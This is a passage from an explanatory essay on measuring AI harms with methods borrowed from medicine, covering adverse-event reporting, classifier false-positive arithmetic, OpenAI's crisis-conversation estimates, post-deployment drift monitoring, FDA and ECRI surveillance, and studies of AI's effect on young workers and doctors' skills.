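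If rⱼ is the risk of problem j in each use, and qⱼ is the chance that someone reports it, the expected share of reports that concern problem i is

rᵢqᵢ / Σ rⱼqⱼ.

The number of uses cancels out, so the method works without a denominator but can't give a risk. Even the 3 and 5 per million are rates of reports rather than errors. A news story about wrong doses could quickly double q for Scribe A, and q is close to zero in a hospital where nobody checks the notes.

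Investigators treat a signal as a reason to look further. They read the individual reports, remove duplicates and look for data that include total use, so they can calculate a rate. For AI systems, they also need the model version in each report. Without it, years of reports about earlier versions may hide a fault that began with last month's update.

ECRI, a US nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, has run a reporting network for device problems since 1972 and has now extended it to AI errors and near misses. Staff can report confidentially, and ECRI investigates and tells them what it found. According to ECRI, no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong output or how often that output reaches a patient.

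ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk. In the year before the survey, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% hadn't, and 35% were unsure. Eleven people (about 9%) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how often the tools fail. The 35% who were unsure may be the most important result for anyone running a reporting scheme, because people don't report errors they can't recognise, and an invented sentence in a clinical note looks much like a true one.

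### Searching records and following devices

Active surveillance looks for problems instead of waiting for someone to notice them. The FDA's Sentinel system lets researchers calculate rates and compare people who took a drug with people who didn't. *FDA Awards Contract to Develop Sentinel System Pilot*, from Becker's ASC, describes the system at its pilot stage.

The method depends on a record of who got the drug and when. Prescriptions provide that record for drugs, but insurance claims generally don't show whether AI drafted the doctor's note, let alone which version. The studies that searched psychiatric records for harm from chatbots had to rely on clinicians happening to mention chatbot use. A hospital could fix this for its own tools by storing the model version with every output. Researchers could then check, for example, whether doctors corrected more prescriptions in the week after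 a visit once the vendor updated its AI scribe.

A registry goes further by following everyone who receives a given product. In 2010, the manufacturer DePuy recalled its ASR hip implants after data from the joint registry for England and Wales showed that about one in eight needed repeat surgery within five years. A surgeon who had used ten of these implants might have seen one or two fail and blamed bad luck. The registry could detect the pattern because it recorded the model of each implant and every later operation. Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, but these mostly describe the systems and don't follow the people affected.

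### Finding rare conversations in a provider's logs

The company behind a chatbot logs its conversations, so it knows the total number, which it needs to calculate how often a problem occurs. The few conversations that matter are hard to find because people can't read them all, so the company uses a classifier, which is software that sorts conversations into categories.

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 (0.1%) involves a mental-health crisis. The classifier flags 90% of these, which is its sensitivity, and correctly leaves 99% of the others alone, which is its specificity. In 100,000 conversations, it would give these results:

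| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No crisis | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged conversations, or about 8%, are true cases. The classifier wrongly flags just 1% of ordinary conversations, but there are so many of these that the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones by 11 to 1.

Reporting the share of flagged conversations as the share of crises would overstate the problem elevenfold. The number of flags would also understate a change. If crises became twice as common, it would rise by only 8%, from 1,089 to 1,178.

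A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them. The estimated share of true cases is

(share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

which here gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 0.1%. But the correction is very sensitive to small errors. If the specificity were really 98.9% and the company believed it was 99%, the same formula would give 0.21%, about double the truth.

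Human reviewers can remove false alarms, but they would have to read about 12 flagged conversations for each true case. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages. Finding the cases the classifier missed is even harder, because only about one in 9,900 unflagged conversations is a true case.

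### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of rare conversation.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

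The suicide figures use slightly different definitions. The one for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT has about 800 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them is about 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Some users show more than one kind of sign, so the share with at least one could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%, which is the sum of the three shares.

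For these estimates to hold, the classifier would have to flag very few ordinary users by mistake. If its specificity were 99% for each user, it would wrongly flag about 1% of users, 14 times the estimate for psychosis and mania. If 0.07% is the share of users it flagged, then for even half of those flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary user in 2,900. For messages, the limit would be one in 20,000. Heavy users are also more likely to be wrongly flagged, because someone who sends 200 messages a week has twenty times as many chances of a false flag as someone who sends ten.

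OpenAI may well have met these limits or corrected for false alarms, but its post gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error for the estimates. OpenAI explains the problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a rare disease, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods and users change.

The estimates also count signs in text, not diagnoses. OpenAI's 0.15% does not show that ChatGPT users are safer than US adults in general, about 5% of whom say in surveys that they seriously thought about suicide in the past year. Survey respondents are all asked directly, about a whole year, while the logs contain only what people chose to type in a week. The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone better or worse.

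In its post, OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about severe mental-health symptoms and in those about suicide, and by about 80% in conversations showing emotional reliance. If OpenAI graded both versions in the same way, this comparison can be more trustworthy than the estimates of how many users are in crisis, because many of the grader's errors would affect both versions. But the standard itself is uncertain, since clinicians who judged whether responses were desirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

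A system can detect a crisis and still fail to act on it. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of such failures, along with OpenAI's first report on how teenagers use its products. If parents receive few alerts, the number of alerts can't show whether there are few crises or the safeguards are failing.

### Noticing that a model has got worse

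A hospital needs to know whether a model still works as well as it did at launch. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe three changes in the data that can make a model less accurate. In a covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but the same symptoms still indicate the same diseases, as when a hospital starts treating more elderly people. In a label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. In concept drift, the same information starts to mean something different. For example, if new guidelines require a blood test for everyone, an order for that test no longer suggests that a doctor is worried.

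Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals test whether the data have changed and, if so, whether accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable amount. If M₀ is the accuracy at launch, M₁ the accuracy now and τ the largest acceptable fall, the hospital raises an alarm only when its data are hard to reconcile with

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ.

Suppose a model caught 90% of cases at launch, the hospital will accept a fall to 85%, and a recent check found that the model caught 82%. If the check included 100 confirmed cases, the true figure could easily still be 85% (one-sided p = 0.20). With 400 confirmed cases, a true figure of 85% becomes unlikely (p = 0.046). If 2% of patients have the condition, finding 400 cases means following about 20,000 patients, and staff have to establish who was ill without relying on the model.

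This shortage of confirmed answers is the main obstacle, and acting on a model's warnings can make the shortage worse. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, a correct warning may look like a false alarm in the records.

Checking only the model's inputs is quicker than measuring its accuracy, since nobody has to confirm a diagnosis. But a change in the inputs doesn't always reduce accuracy, and accuracy can fall without any visible change in the inputs if the relationship between inputs and diagnoses shifts (concept drift). A serious decline for a small group of patients can also have little effect on the average. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% for 5% of patients and stays the same for everyone else, overall accuracy drops by only 1.5 points.

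Breaking the results down by patient group helps, but each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. Even a single test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in 12 independent monthly checks. Statisticians have methods for controlling false alarms across many tests. They can also use CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, to add up small deviations over time. Each month, the hospital subtracts an allowance from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total, which never falls below zero. If it expects 10 errors a month and sets the allowance at 12, then months with 14, 15, 13 and 16 errors bring the total to 2, 5, 6 and 10. If the hospital had decided to investigate once the total passed 9, it would do so in the fourth month, although no single month looked very unusual.

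Dolin and colleagues deal only with models that predict something, such as whether a patient has a disease. Monitoring a chatbot or an AI scribe is harder because many different outputs may be acceptable, so a person or a language model has to grade them. If a language model grades them, a change in the grader can look like a change in the system being monitored.

### What the FDA and hospitals have in place

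A review by Muralidharan and colleagues, cited by Dolin and colleagues, found a plan for surveillance after release for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA. The review relied on the public summaries of 692 devices, so some manufacturers may monitor their products without saying so in those summaries. A plan also doesn't guarantee that anyone carries it out.

MAUDE, the FDA's main database of problems with medical devices, contains few reports about AI. Babic and colleagues found fewer than 1,000 from 2010 to 2023 for more than 800 AI devices, and a handful of devices accounted for nearly all of them. The other devices may be very safe, hospitals may hardly use them, or staff may not realise when the AI is wrong. MAUDE can't be used to tell which explanation is right because it doesn't record how often people use each device.

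The reporting form has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, as the American Hospital Association (AHA) pointed out in a letter to the FDA. A model that slowly becomes less accurate because the patients have changed may not fit any of these categories, since the software is running as designed and it may be impossible to trace any one patient's injury to it. The AHA suggested adding fields for a model's stability and for differences between its training data and its current patients.

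In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a reassessment (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The agency has since hired ECRI to build a monitoring system. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, discussed the contract at a conference in November 2026 but did not give a timetable, state its value or name any hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December.

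*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes a plan to monitor AI devices in a group of US hospitals. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, looking for declining accuracy and for problems in how the devices fit into hospitals' work. It will publish interactive dashboards and evaluation reports. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027, so a full year of newly collected data probably won't be available before 2028.

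Comparing hospitals could fill a gap, because it shows whether a poor result comes from the device or from one site. The Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model couldn't show this on its own. ECRI will need to cover more patients to detect rarer harms. If 20 hospitals each used a device on 5,000 patients a year, they would probably see no case in a year of a harm that affects one patient in a million. Hospitals that volunteer may also have better technical staff than those that don't, which would make the devices look more reliable than they are elsewhere.

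The system will also miss some of the most widely used tools. Respondents to ECRI's survey had encountered AI scribes more often than any other AI tool (37%), but the FDA doesn't generally regulate scribes as medical devices. ECRI will also have to set priorities among the more than 1,600 authorised devices. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman (2025) proposes concentrating on devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and leaving the rest to the ordinary safety rules. That seems sensible, although surveillance is partly meant to find harms that nobody predicted.

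Even a good monitoring system helps only if someone can act on its warnings. Schabacker wants hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who can override it, who can suspend it and who can declare it safe to use again. He also questions how much protection a doctor's review provides. Even if a doctor glances at every X-ray the software has read, the hospital doesn't know how often the doctor catches a serious mistake unless it audits those reviews.

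### Counting incidents

Outside medicine, much of the public record consists of incident databases. The best known is the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, which collects press stories and other public accounts of harm and groups those about the same event. Stanford's AI Index used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. If AI use doubled from 2023 to 2024, incidents per use fell by 22%. Press interest in AI may also have grown, which would raise the count even if neither use nor risk had changed.

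These databases are more useful as catalogues of failures. A company that plans to release a chatbot for customers can look up what went wrong with earlier ones and test for the same faults. But the databases mostly contain events dramatic enough to make the news. An AI scribe that omits a minor detail from every tenth note could do more total harm than one spectacular failure, and it would probably never be recorded there.

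Companies could supply the missing denominators, but often don't. In their review of research on AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) list incomplete denominators as a typical weakness of companies' safety reports and product records.

### Why a crash report isn't a driving test

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that people repeatedly treat data collected for regulators as if they were designed to measure which system is better. Their main examples are two American reporting schemes that cover self-driving cars. Under California's older rules, companies testing these cars reported their mileage and their disengagements, which are occasions when the car stops driving itself, often because a person takes over. The other scheme, which is federal, collects crash reports.

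Lin and colleagues identify four kinds of mismatch between such data and a claim about safety. One is that the event may not measure safety. A company that tells its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than a reckless competitor with identical software. Another is exposure. A company whose cars drive ten times as far will have more crashes at the same risk per mile. The federal reports don't include the mileage needed to correct for this, and several reports may describe the same crash.

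Driving conditions also affect disengagement counts. Fifty disengagements in 100,000 miles of city traffic may reflect better driving than ten over the same distance on quiet suburban roads. Companies also differ in what they can detect. If two AI developers each have 100 serious incidents a year, but one notices 80 and the other notices 20, the more careful developer would look four times as dangerous in a public count. The same problem could affect the incident reports that some new laws require from AI developers.

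Better data can solve part of the problem by providing a denominator and a comparison. Kusano and colleagues compared the crash rate of Waymo's driverless cars over 7.14 million miles with estimates of the rate for human drivers. That distance is far too short to assess the rarest outcomes. Even with no deaths, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 42 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 30 times the overall US rate. Waymo has since published results for over 100 million miles, which narrows the range considerably.

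Lin and colleagues propose that anyone making such a comparison first write an "evaluation contract" that states the capability, the outcome measured, the amount of use, the conditions, how the data were collected and what the system is being compared with. Their argument rests on reasoning and one main example, so it doesn't show how often people make this mistake with other AI systems. Compliance data can still be useful, because a sudden rise in one company's crashes deserves an investigation even if nobody can say how that company compares with its competitors.

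### Who holds the logs

Waymo could calculate its crash rate because it knew its own mileage. AI developers similarly have the best data on how people use their products, but they also have a commercial interest in the results. Outsiders have few ways to get access. A developer can invite them to collaborate. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study of emotional use of ChatGPT that OpenAI conducted with the MIT Media Lab. Authorities can also demand information. The Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several US states subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of possible harm to users.

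Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. People can then run these models on their own computers. The developer never sees their conversations, so there is no central log to request.

Even a complete chat log doesn't show what happens to the user after the conversation. If a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to rest and they have a heart attack that night, the developer usually has a record only of the conversation, and the hospital only of the heart attack. Researchers could ask volunteers, including people who had no problems, to share both their chat histories and their health records. Volunteers might differ from other users, but researchers could see what the chatbot advised, what happened next and how many volunteers received similar advice without coming to harm.

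## Can monitoring show that AI has changed a society?

Monitoring can show that jobs or skills have changed across a society, and whether they changed most where AI is most useful. It hasn't yet shown that AI caused such a change. The strongest evidence concerns young people in jobs that AI could affect. Their employment has fallen behind in the United States and Denmark since 2022, but it isn't clear how much AI contributed.

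### Which jobs count as exposed

Few countries record who uses AI at work, so researchers usually estimate exposure from a person's occupation. They start with a list of the tasks in each occupation, and people or a language model rate whether AI could speed up each one. In a widely used score by Eloundou and colleagues, a task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if that would require extra software:

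β = E₁ + 0.5 × E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are the shares of tasks of each kind. If an occupation has ten tasks, of which four need only the model and three need extra software, its score is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55. Mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders are among the most exposed workers that Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, lists.

This measure is crude because a high score means only that AI could speed up the work. Employers may not use it, or may use it without needing fewer people. A court, for example, may want a human reporter regardless of what the software can do. Another approach is to count what people use AI for. Anthropic sorts conversations with its Claude models by task, and separates those in which Claude does the task from those in which it helps a person do it. This measures actual use, but only by one company's customers.

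### Young workers in the United States

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP to follow full-time workers at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million people each month. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compare the two most exposed groups with the other three. The table shows employment of workers aged 22 to 25, indexed to 100 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

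| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed jobs | 100 | 89 | −11 |
| Less exposed jobs | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Difference | 0 | −21 | −21 |

This difference-in-differences comparison subtracts one group's change from the other's, which removes anything that affected both equally, such as general economic growth. If the more exposed jobs had kept pace, they would stand at 110 instead of 89, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe employment as 19% below where it would have been. The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, which nobody can observe.

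Data on older workers provide a partial check. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed jobs grew by about 10%, and experienced workers showed no gap like the one among younger workers. The study also finds no widespread job loss. Employment rose by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The headline figure has risen with each version of the study. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* first reported a relative decline of 13% in August 2025, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 16% that November. Part of the rise to 19% comes from a change of method, because the earlier figures adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Under the current method, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025.

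The team now publishes regular updates with ADP. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations grew by 0.1% in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed.

### Danish firms that adopted chatbots

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) identified which workers and workplaces in Denmark had adopted AI by surveying people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and teachers. The study linked about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

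Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4% if it didn't, but the gap existed before ChatGPT came out. When Humlum and Vestergaard instead compared changes since November 2022, they found no effect on pay or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This limit is looser than the one in their original 2025 paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, which ruled out effects larger than 1%, according to FlowingData (2025).

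Early-career employment also fell in several of these occupations in Denmark. The share of early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from roughly 8%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't differ from the others, and the data rule out an effect larger than a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so their adoption could account for at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, of the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard call this a small fraction, but it is nearly a quarter. Adoption may therefore have contributed, but it can't be the main cause unless it also affected workplaces that didn't encourage chatbots.

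The clearest change was that, by December 2024, chatbot users had shifted more of their working hours into a new occupation than non-users had. The difference was about 4% of a full-time job. Chatbots may have helped them switch, or people learning a new job may find chatbots especially useful.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both studies find that young people have lost ground in exposed jobs. The American study compares occupations, while the Danish one compares workplaces within the same occupations.

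If every employer of software developers hired fewer beginners because it expected AI to do their work soon, a comparison of occupations would show a decline, but a comparison of employers that have adopted AI with those that haven't would show no difference. The same pattern would appear if high interest rates had made all these employers cautious. Together, the studies are evidence against the simple explanation that firms adopted chatbots and then needed fewer beginners, at least in Denmark up to 2024. They can't distinguish an effect of AI that reaches all employers from a cause unrelated to AI.

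The American data run 18 months longer, and AI agents spread during that time. This can't fully explain the difference, since the gap between the most and least exposed young Americans was already about 13 percentage points by 2024.

Denmark also had no unexposed group. Even where employers didn't encourage chatbot use, provide chatbots or offer training, 41% of workers had used one at work. Encouragement alone raised this to 76%. If AI cut the hiring of beginners by 10% at a workplace where everyone used it, and proportionally less elsewhere, hiring would fall by 7.6% at the workplaces with encouragement and 4.1% at the others. Comparing the two groups would show an effect of only 3.5 percentage points. This difference will shrink further as more people use AI.

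AI can also affect people who never use it. In the Danish survey, 10% of teachers who hadn't used chatbots said AI had given them new work, mostly dealing with students' use of it. Economists call an effect on the comparison group the "missing intercept", because subtracting non-users' outcomes from users' outcomes removes it. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that this effect is small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said AI hadn't affected their earnings. But everyone they surveyed had a job in one of the 11 occupations, so the survey missed young people who had failed to get one.

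Spillovers can exaggerate the American result. For every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 57 had more exposed jobs and 43 had less exposed ones. By June 2026, there were about 51 and 47. If the four extra workers took less exposed jobs only because they couldn't find more exposed ones, the less exposed group wouldn't have grown without AI, and the true shortfall would be 11% rather than 19%.

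### Interest rates, education and missing jobs

The Federal Reserve began raising US interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Companies were also recovering from a pandemic hiring boom, and a tax change had made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changed their estimate of the gap between the most and least exposed occupations only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. However, the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected office jobs.

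Education matters more. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the estimated gap, from 18 points to 9. Adding interest rates and remote work to the model lowers the estimate to 8 points, and it is no longer statistically significant.

Either figure could be the better estimate. If disrupted schooling during the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, the smaller one is closer to the truth. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

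These rival causes also make it harder to interpret a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. The report projects the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment forward and finds that the United States has about 31.9 million such jobs instead of the expected 33.4 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers think employers are hiring fewer people rather than laying them off. They name AI as a possible cause, along with interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

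The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on the trend line. If the underlying growth rate had been half a percentage point lower in each of the seven years after 2019, perhaps because more people were retiring, the expected number of jobs would fall by about 1.1 million, removing roughly three-quarters of the gap. The choice of sectors also matters. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Burning Glass's chief economist, Levanon, counted twice as many in finance, information, and professional and business services.

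White-collar sectors' output has kept growing while their employment has fallen 1.9% from its peak, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). AI could produce this pattern, but so could companies learning to manage without staff they had hired too hastily. Employment peaked in November 2022, before employers had time to start using ChatGPT, so AI is unlikely to have started the decline.

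### What Bradford Hill would have asked

In 1965, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out nine considerations to guide judgement about whether an association is causal. They can be applied to the decline in young people's employment.

Hill's first consideration was the strength of the association. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) recounts that smokers had 9 to 30 times the usual risk of lung cancer. Any other cause of such a large difference would have to be very closely tied to smoking. A 19% gap in employment is much easier to explain in other ways, and differences in education alone may account for half of it.

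The decline appears in every region of the United States and with five other measures of exposure, but all of these results come from the same ADP payroll data. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in ADP's data but only 2.2 points in a national census survey, with an interval that included zero. The two estimates were close for professional, information and financial services (21.3 and 23.1 points). They differed most for education, health and public administration, where changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference.

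The association is concentrated among young workers and in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, which favours AI as the explanation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in this kind of use, while use that assists workers had no clear association with employment growth. But the decline comes from reduced hiring, and any general hiring slowdown would hurt people starting their careers more than those who already have jobs.

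Timing is the weakest part of the case that AI caused the change. Relative to the least exposed jobs, the most exposed ones gained about 13 points early in the pandemic, lost them again by November 2022, and then lost another 17. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that a return to normal should have stopped at the old level, which is a good argument against the pandemic boom being the whole explanation. But the exposed jobs were losing about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT came out, so the decline did not obviously speed up.

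Hill also looked for a gradient, such as higher cancer rates among heavier smokers. Compared with the least exposed fifth of occupations, employment growth for young workers was 4 points higher in the second fifth, but 1, 15 and 18 points lower in the third, fourth and most exposed fifths. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states with the highest use of Claude, and fell least in the states with the lowest use. This fits an effect of AI, although these states may differ in other ways. The Danish workplaces showed no gradient.

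The explanation is plausible because AI may replace book knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through experience, and beginners have mostly book knowledge. It fits less well with the data on pay. If employers wanted fewer beginners, we might expect starting salaries to fall, but they showed no clear relationship with exposure to AI. Employers may be slow to cut salaries.

There is almost no experimental evidence. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, but that was too short to reveal much about hiring. Hill's remaining consideration, analogy, helps little because earlier technologies destroyed some kinds of work and created others.

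AI has plausibly contributed to the decline in employment among young workers in exposed jobs, but how much is unknown. The case that it has reduced white-collar employment as a whole is weaker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early, descriptive indicators rather than causal estimates.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Loss of skill could also spread through a society without anyone reporting an incident. In August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. Afterwards, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used it, so they still did many examinations without AI.

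The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

In 2014, Corley and colleagues found that each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of the patient later developing bowel cancer. If that relationship held here, a six-point fall in the detection rate would mean about 20% more cancers among patients examined without AI.

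But this was a simple before-and-after comparison. The patients may have changed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not account for. The doctors also became busier, with examinations rising from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, and a doctor in a hurry may miss more. Because there were only 19 doctors, a few bad months for some of them could also affect the result more than the interval suggests.

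Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before the software arrived. The difference could be due to chance, but software that helps doctors find growths should have raised the rate. Either the doctors had become so much less attentive that the software couldn't make up for it, or something else was lowering detection in all examinations.

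Three months is also a short time for specialists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less actively because they were used to the software pointing things out. That would still harm patients, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A difference-in-differences comparison between centres that adopted AI and similar centres that did not would help. If detection at the centres without AI had fallen from 28% to 25% over the same months, AI could account for only about three of the six points. Screening programmes that already record each doctor's detection rate could make this comparison across a whole country. They would have to do it while some centres still lack the software, and doctors would need to keep doing some examinations without it so that their unaided skill could be measured.

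### An epidemiology of AI

Tempest-Walters proposes that institutions such as hospitals and banks keep standard records of the advice their experts get from AI. Each record would have eight fields. For a mortgage application, these would include the request, the AI's recommendation to reject it, the reason given (a short employment history), how much harm a mistake could do, and whether the loan officer overrode the advice. A language model would also score how well the recommendation fits the bank's policy and how well evidence supports the reason.

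Incident databases and companies' logs define events in different ways, so AI research could benefit from the kind of standardisation that helped cholesterol research. Laboratories once measured cholesterol too inconsistently for researchers to compare populations. Researchers could reliably link it to heart disease only after a US programme standardised the test across more than 500 laboratories.

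Tempest-Walters presents the claims about populations as a research programme, not as results. So far, a small test on published conversations has shown that the language model gives the same scores when it marks them twice. This demonstrates repeatability, but repeatable scores can still be consistently wrong. The model may also overlook the same errors as the AI it marks. Tempest-Walters acknowledges this circularity and tries to limit it with detailed scoring rules and reference documents.

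A more basic problem is that every record comes from someone who used AI, whereas Doll and Hill could compare smokers with non-smokers. The proposed records could show that one kind of AI advice is often poorly supported, which would be useful to a bank. But showing that AI had changed lending would also require data on loans that people decided without AI and on later defaults. Overrides are also doubtful evidence of bad advice, because clinical officers in the Kenyan trial often ignored good warnings.

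The proposal also requires written policies, an established body of evidence and accountable experts. These requirements exclude most private conversations with chatbots, where some of the slowest changes may happen.

### Harms that build up slowly

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that safety research pays too little attention to changes that build up over repeated use, which it calls "trajectory neglect". In its example, someone repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the person may find it harder to consider any other explanation.

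Li and colleagues give three reasons why researchers could miss this kind of harm. First, no single reply looks bad enough to report. Second, if a chatbot user becomes isolated, the chatbot may have caused the isolation, or the isolation may have led them to the chatbot. Third, researchers have to choose which outcome to measure and over what period, whereas a test of single replies has an obvious target. Averages can also mislead. In one study of adolescents that they cite, social media use was associated with better mood in some, worse mood in others and little change in the rest.

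Li and colleagues' argument is convincing as a criticism of safety tests. A developer that finds no unacceptable reply in a million conversations has learned little about what years of use do to people. The argument isn't evidence that the harm exists, and Li and colleagues don't claim that it is. They note that people using AI companions have reported feeling less lonely for a while. The idea could also become impossible to refute if researchers dismiss every study that finds nothing as too short, so they should specify the harm and the study period before they start.

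Studies of this kind would have to be large. Suppose that regular chatbot use raises the yearly chance of becoming socially isolated from 5% to 6%. In a country with 50 million regular users, 500,000 more people would become isolated each year. A study would need about 8,100 users and 8,100 non-users for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if the two groups were otherwise alike. The groups would probably differ in other ways, so researchers would need to measure people's isolation before they became regular users and then follow them for years.

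## Where does the comparison with medicine hold, and where does it fail?

Medicine is a good guide to collecting evidence about AI, but not to judging how widely that evidence applies. Its main safeguards address chance, bias and self-interest, which can distort a test of software as easily as a test of a pill. But drug researchers can also count on patients getting the same compound and having similar bodies, and general-purpose AI has no full equivalent. Surgery is a closer match than drugs because surgical procedures, like AI systems, change while they are being tested.

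Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, distinguish predictive from generative analogies. In a predictive analogy, someone infers that two things share a further property because they share others, as Thomas Reid did in 1785 when he suggested that Mars might have life because it resembles Earth. In a generative analogy, researchers borrow a way of working, as the physicist George Gamow did when he treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a code to be broken. Ratti and Zuchowski consider the comparison between medicine and AI generative, which seems right. Evaluators can use it to decide which studies to run, but they can't infer from it that an AI tool that has passed a trial deserves the same trust as an approved drug.

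### What carries over

Medical researchers give a new drug to a few people before giving it to many, because a small group is enough to reveal a common harm. If an AI tool harms 1% of its users, releasing it to 500 people would harm about five of them, with a 99% chance of harming at least one, while releasing it to a million at once would harm about 10,000. Starting with the smaller release only helps if someone checks what happened to those 500 people.

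Researchers also state their main claim before a trial, which protects against lucky results. A team that measures 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless tool has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect at the usual 5% level. OpenAI's researchers registered their hypothesis about GPT-5.4 in advance, so readers can see that the results didn't support it.

Comparison groups, surveillance for rare harms and independence from the sponsor are as necessary for AI as for drugs. Independence matters because a company that runs its own tests can choose which ones to publish.

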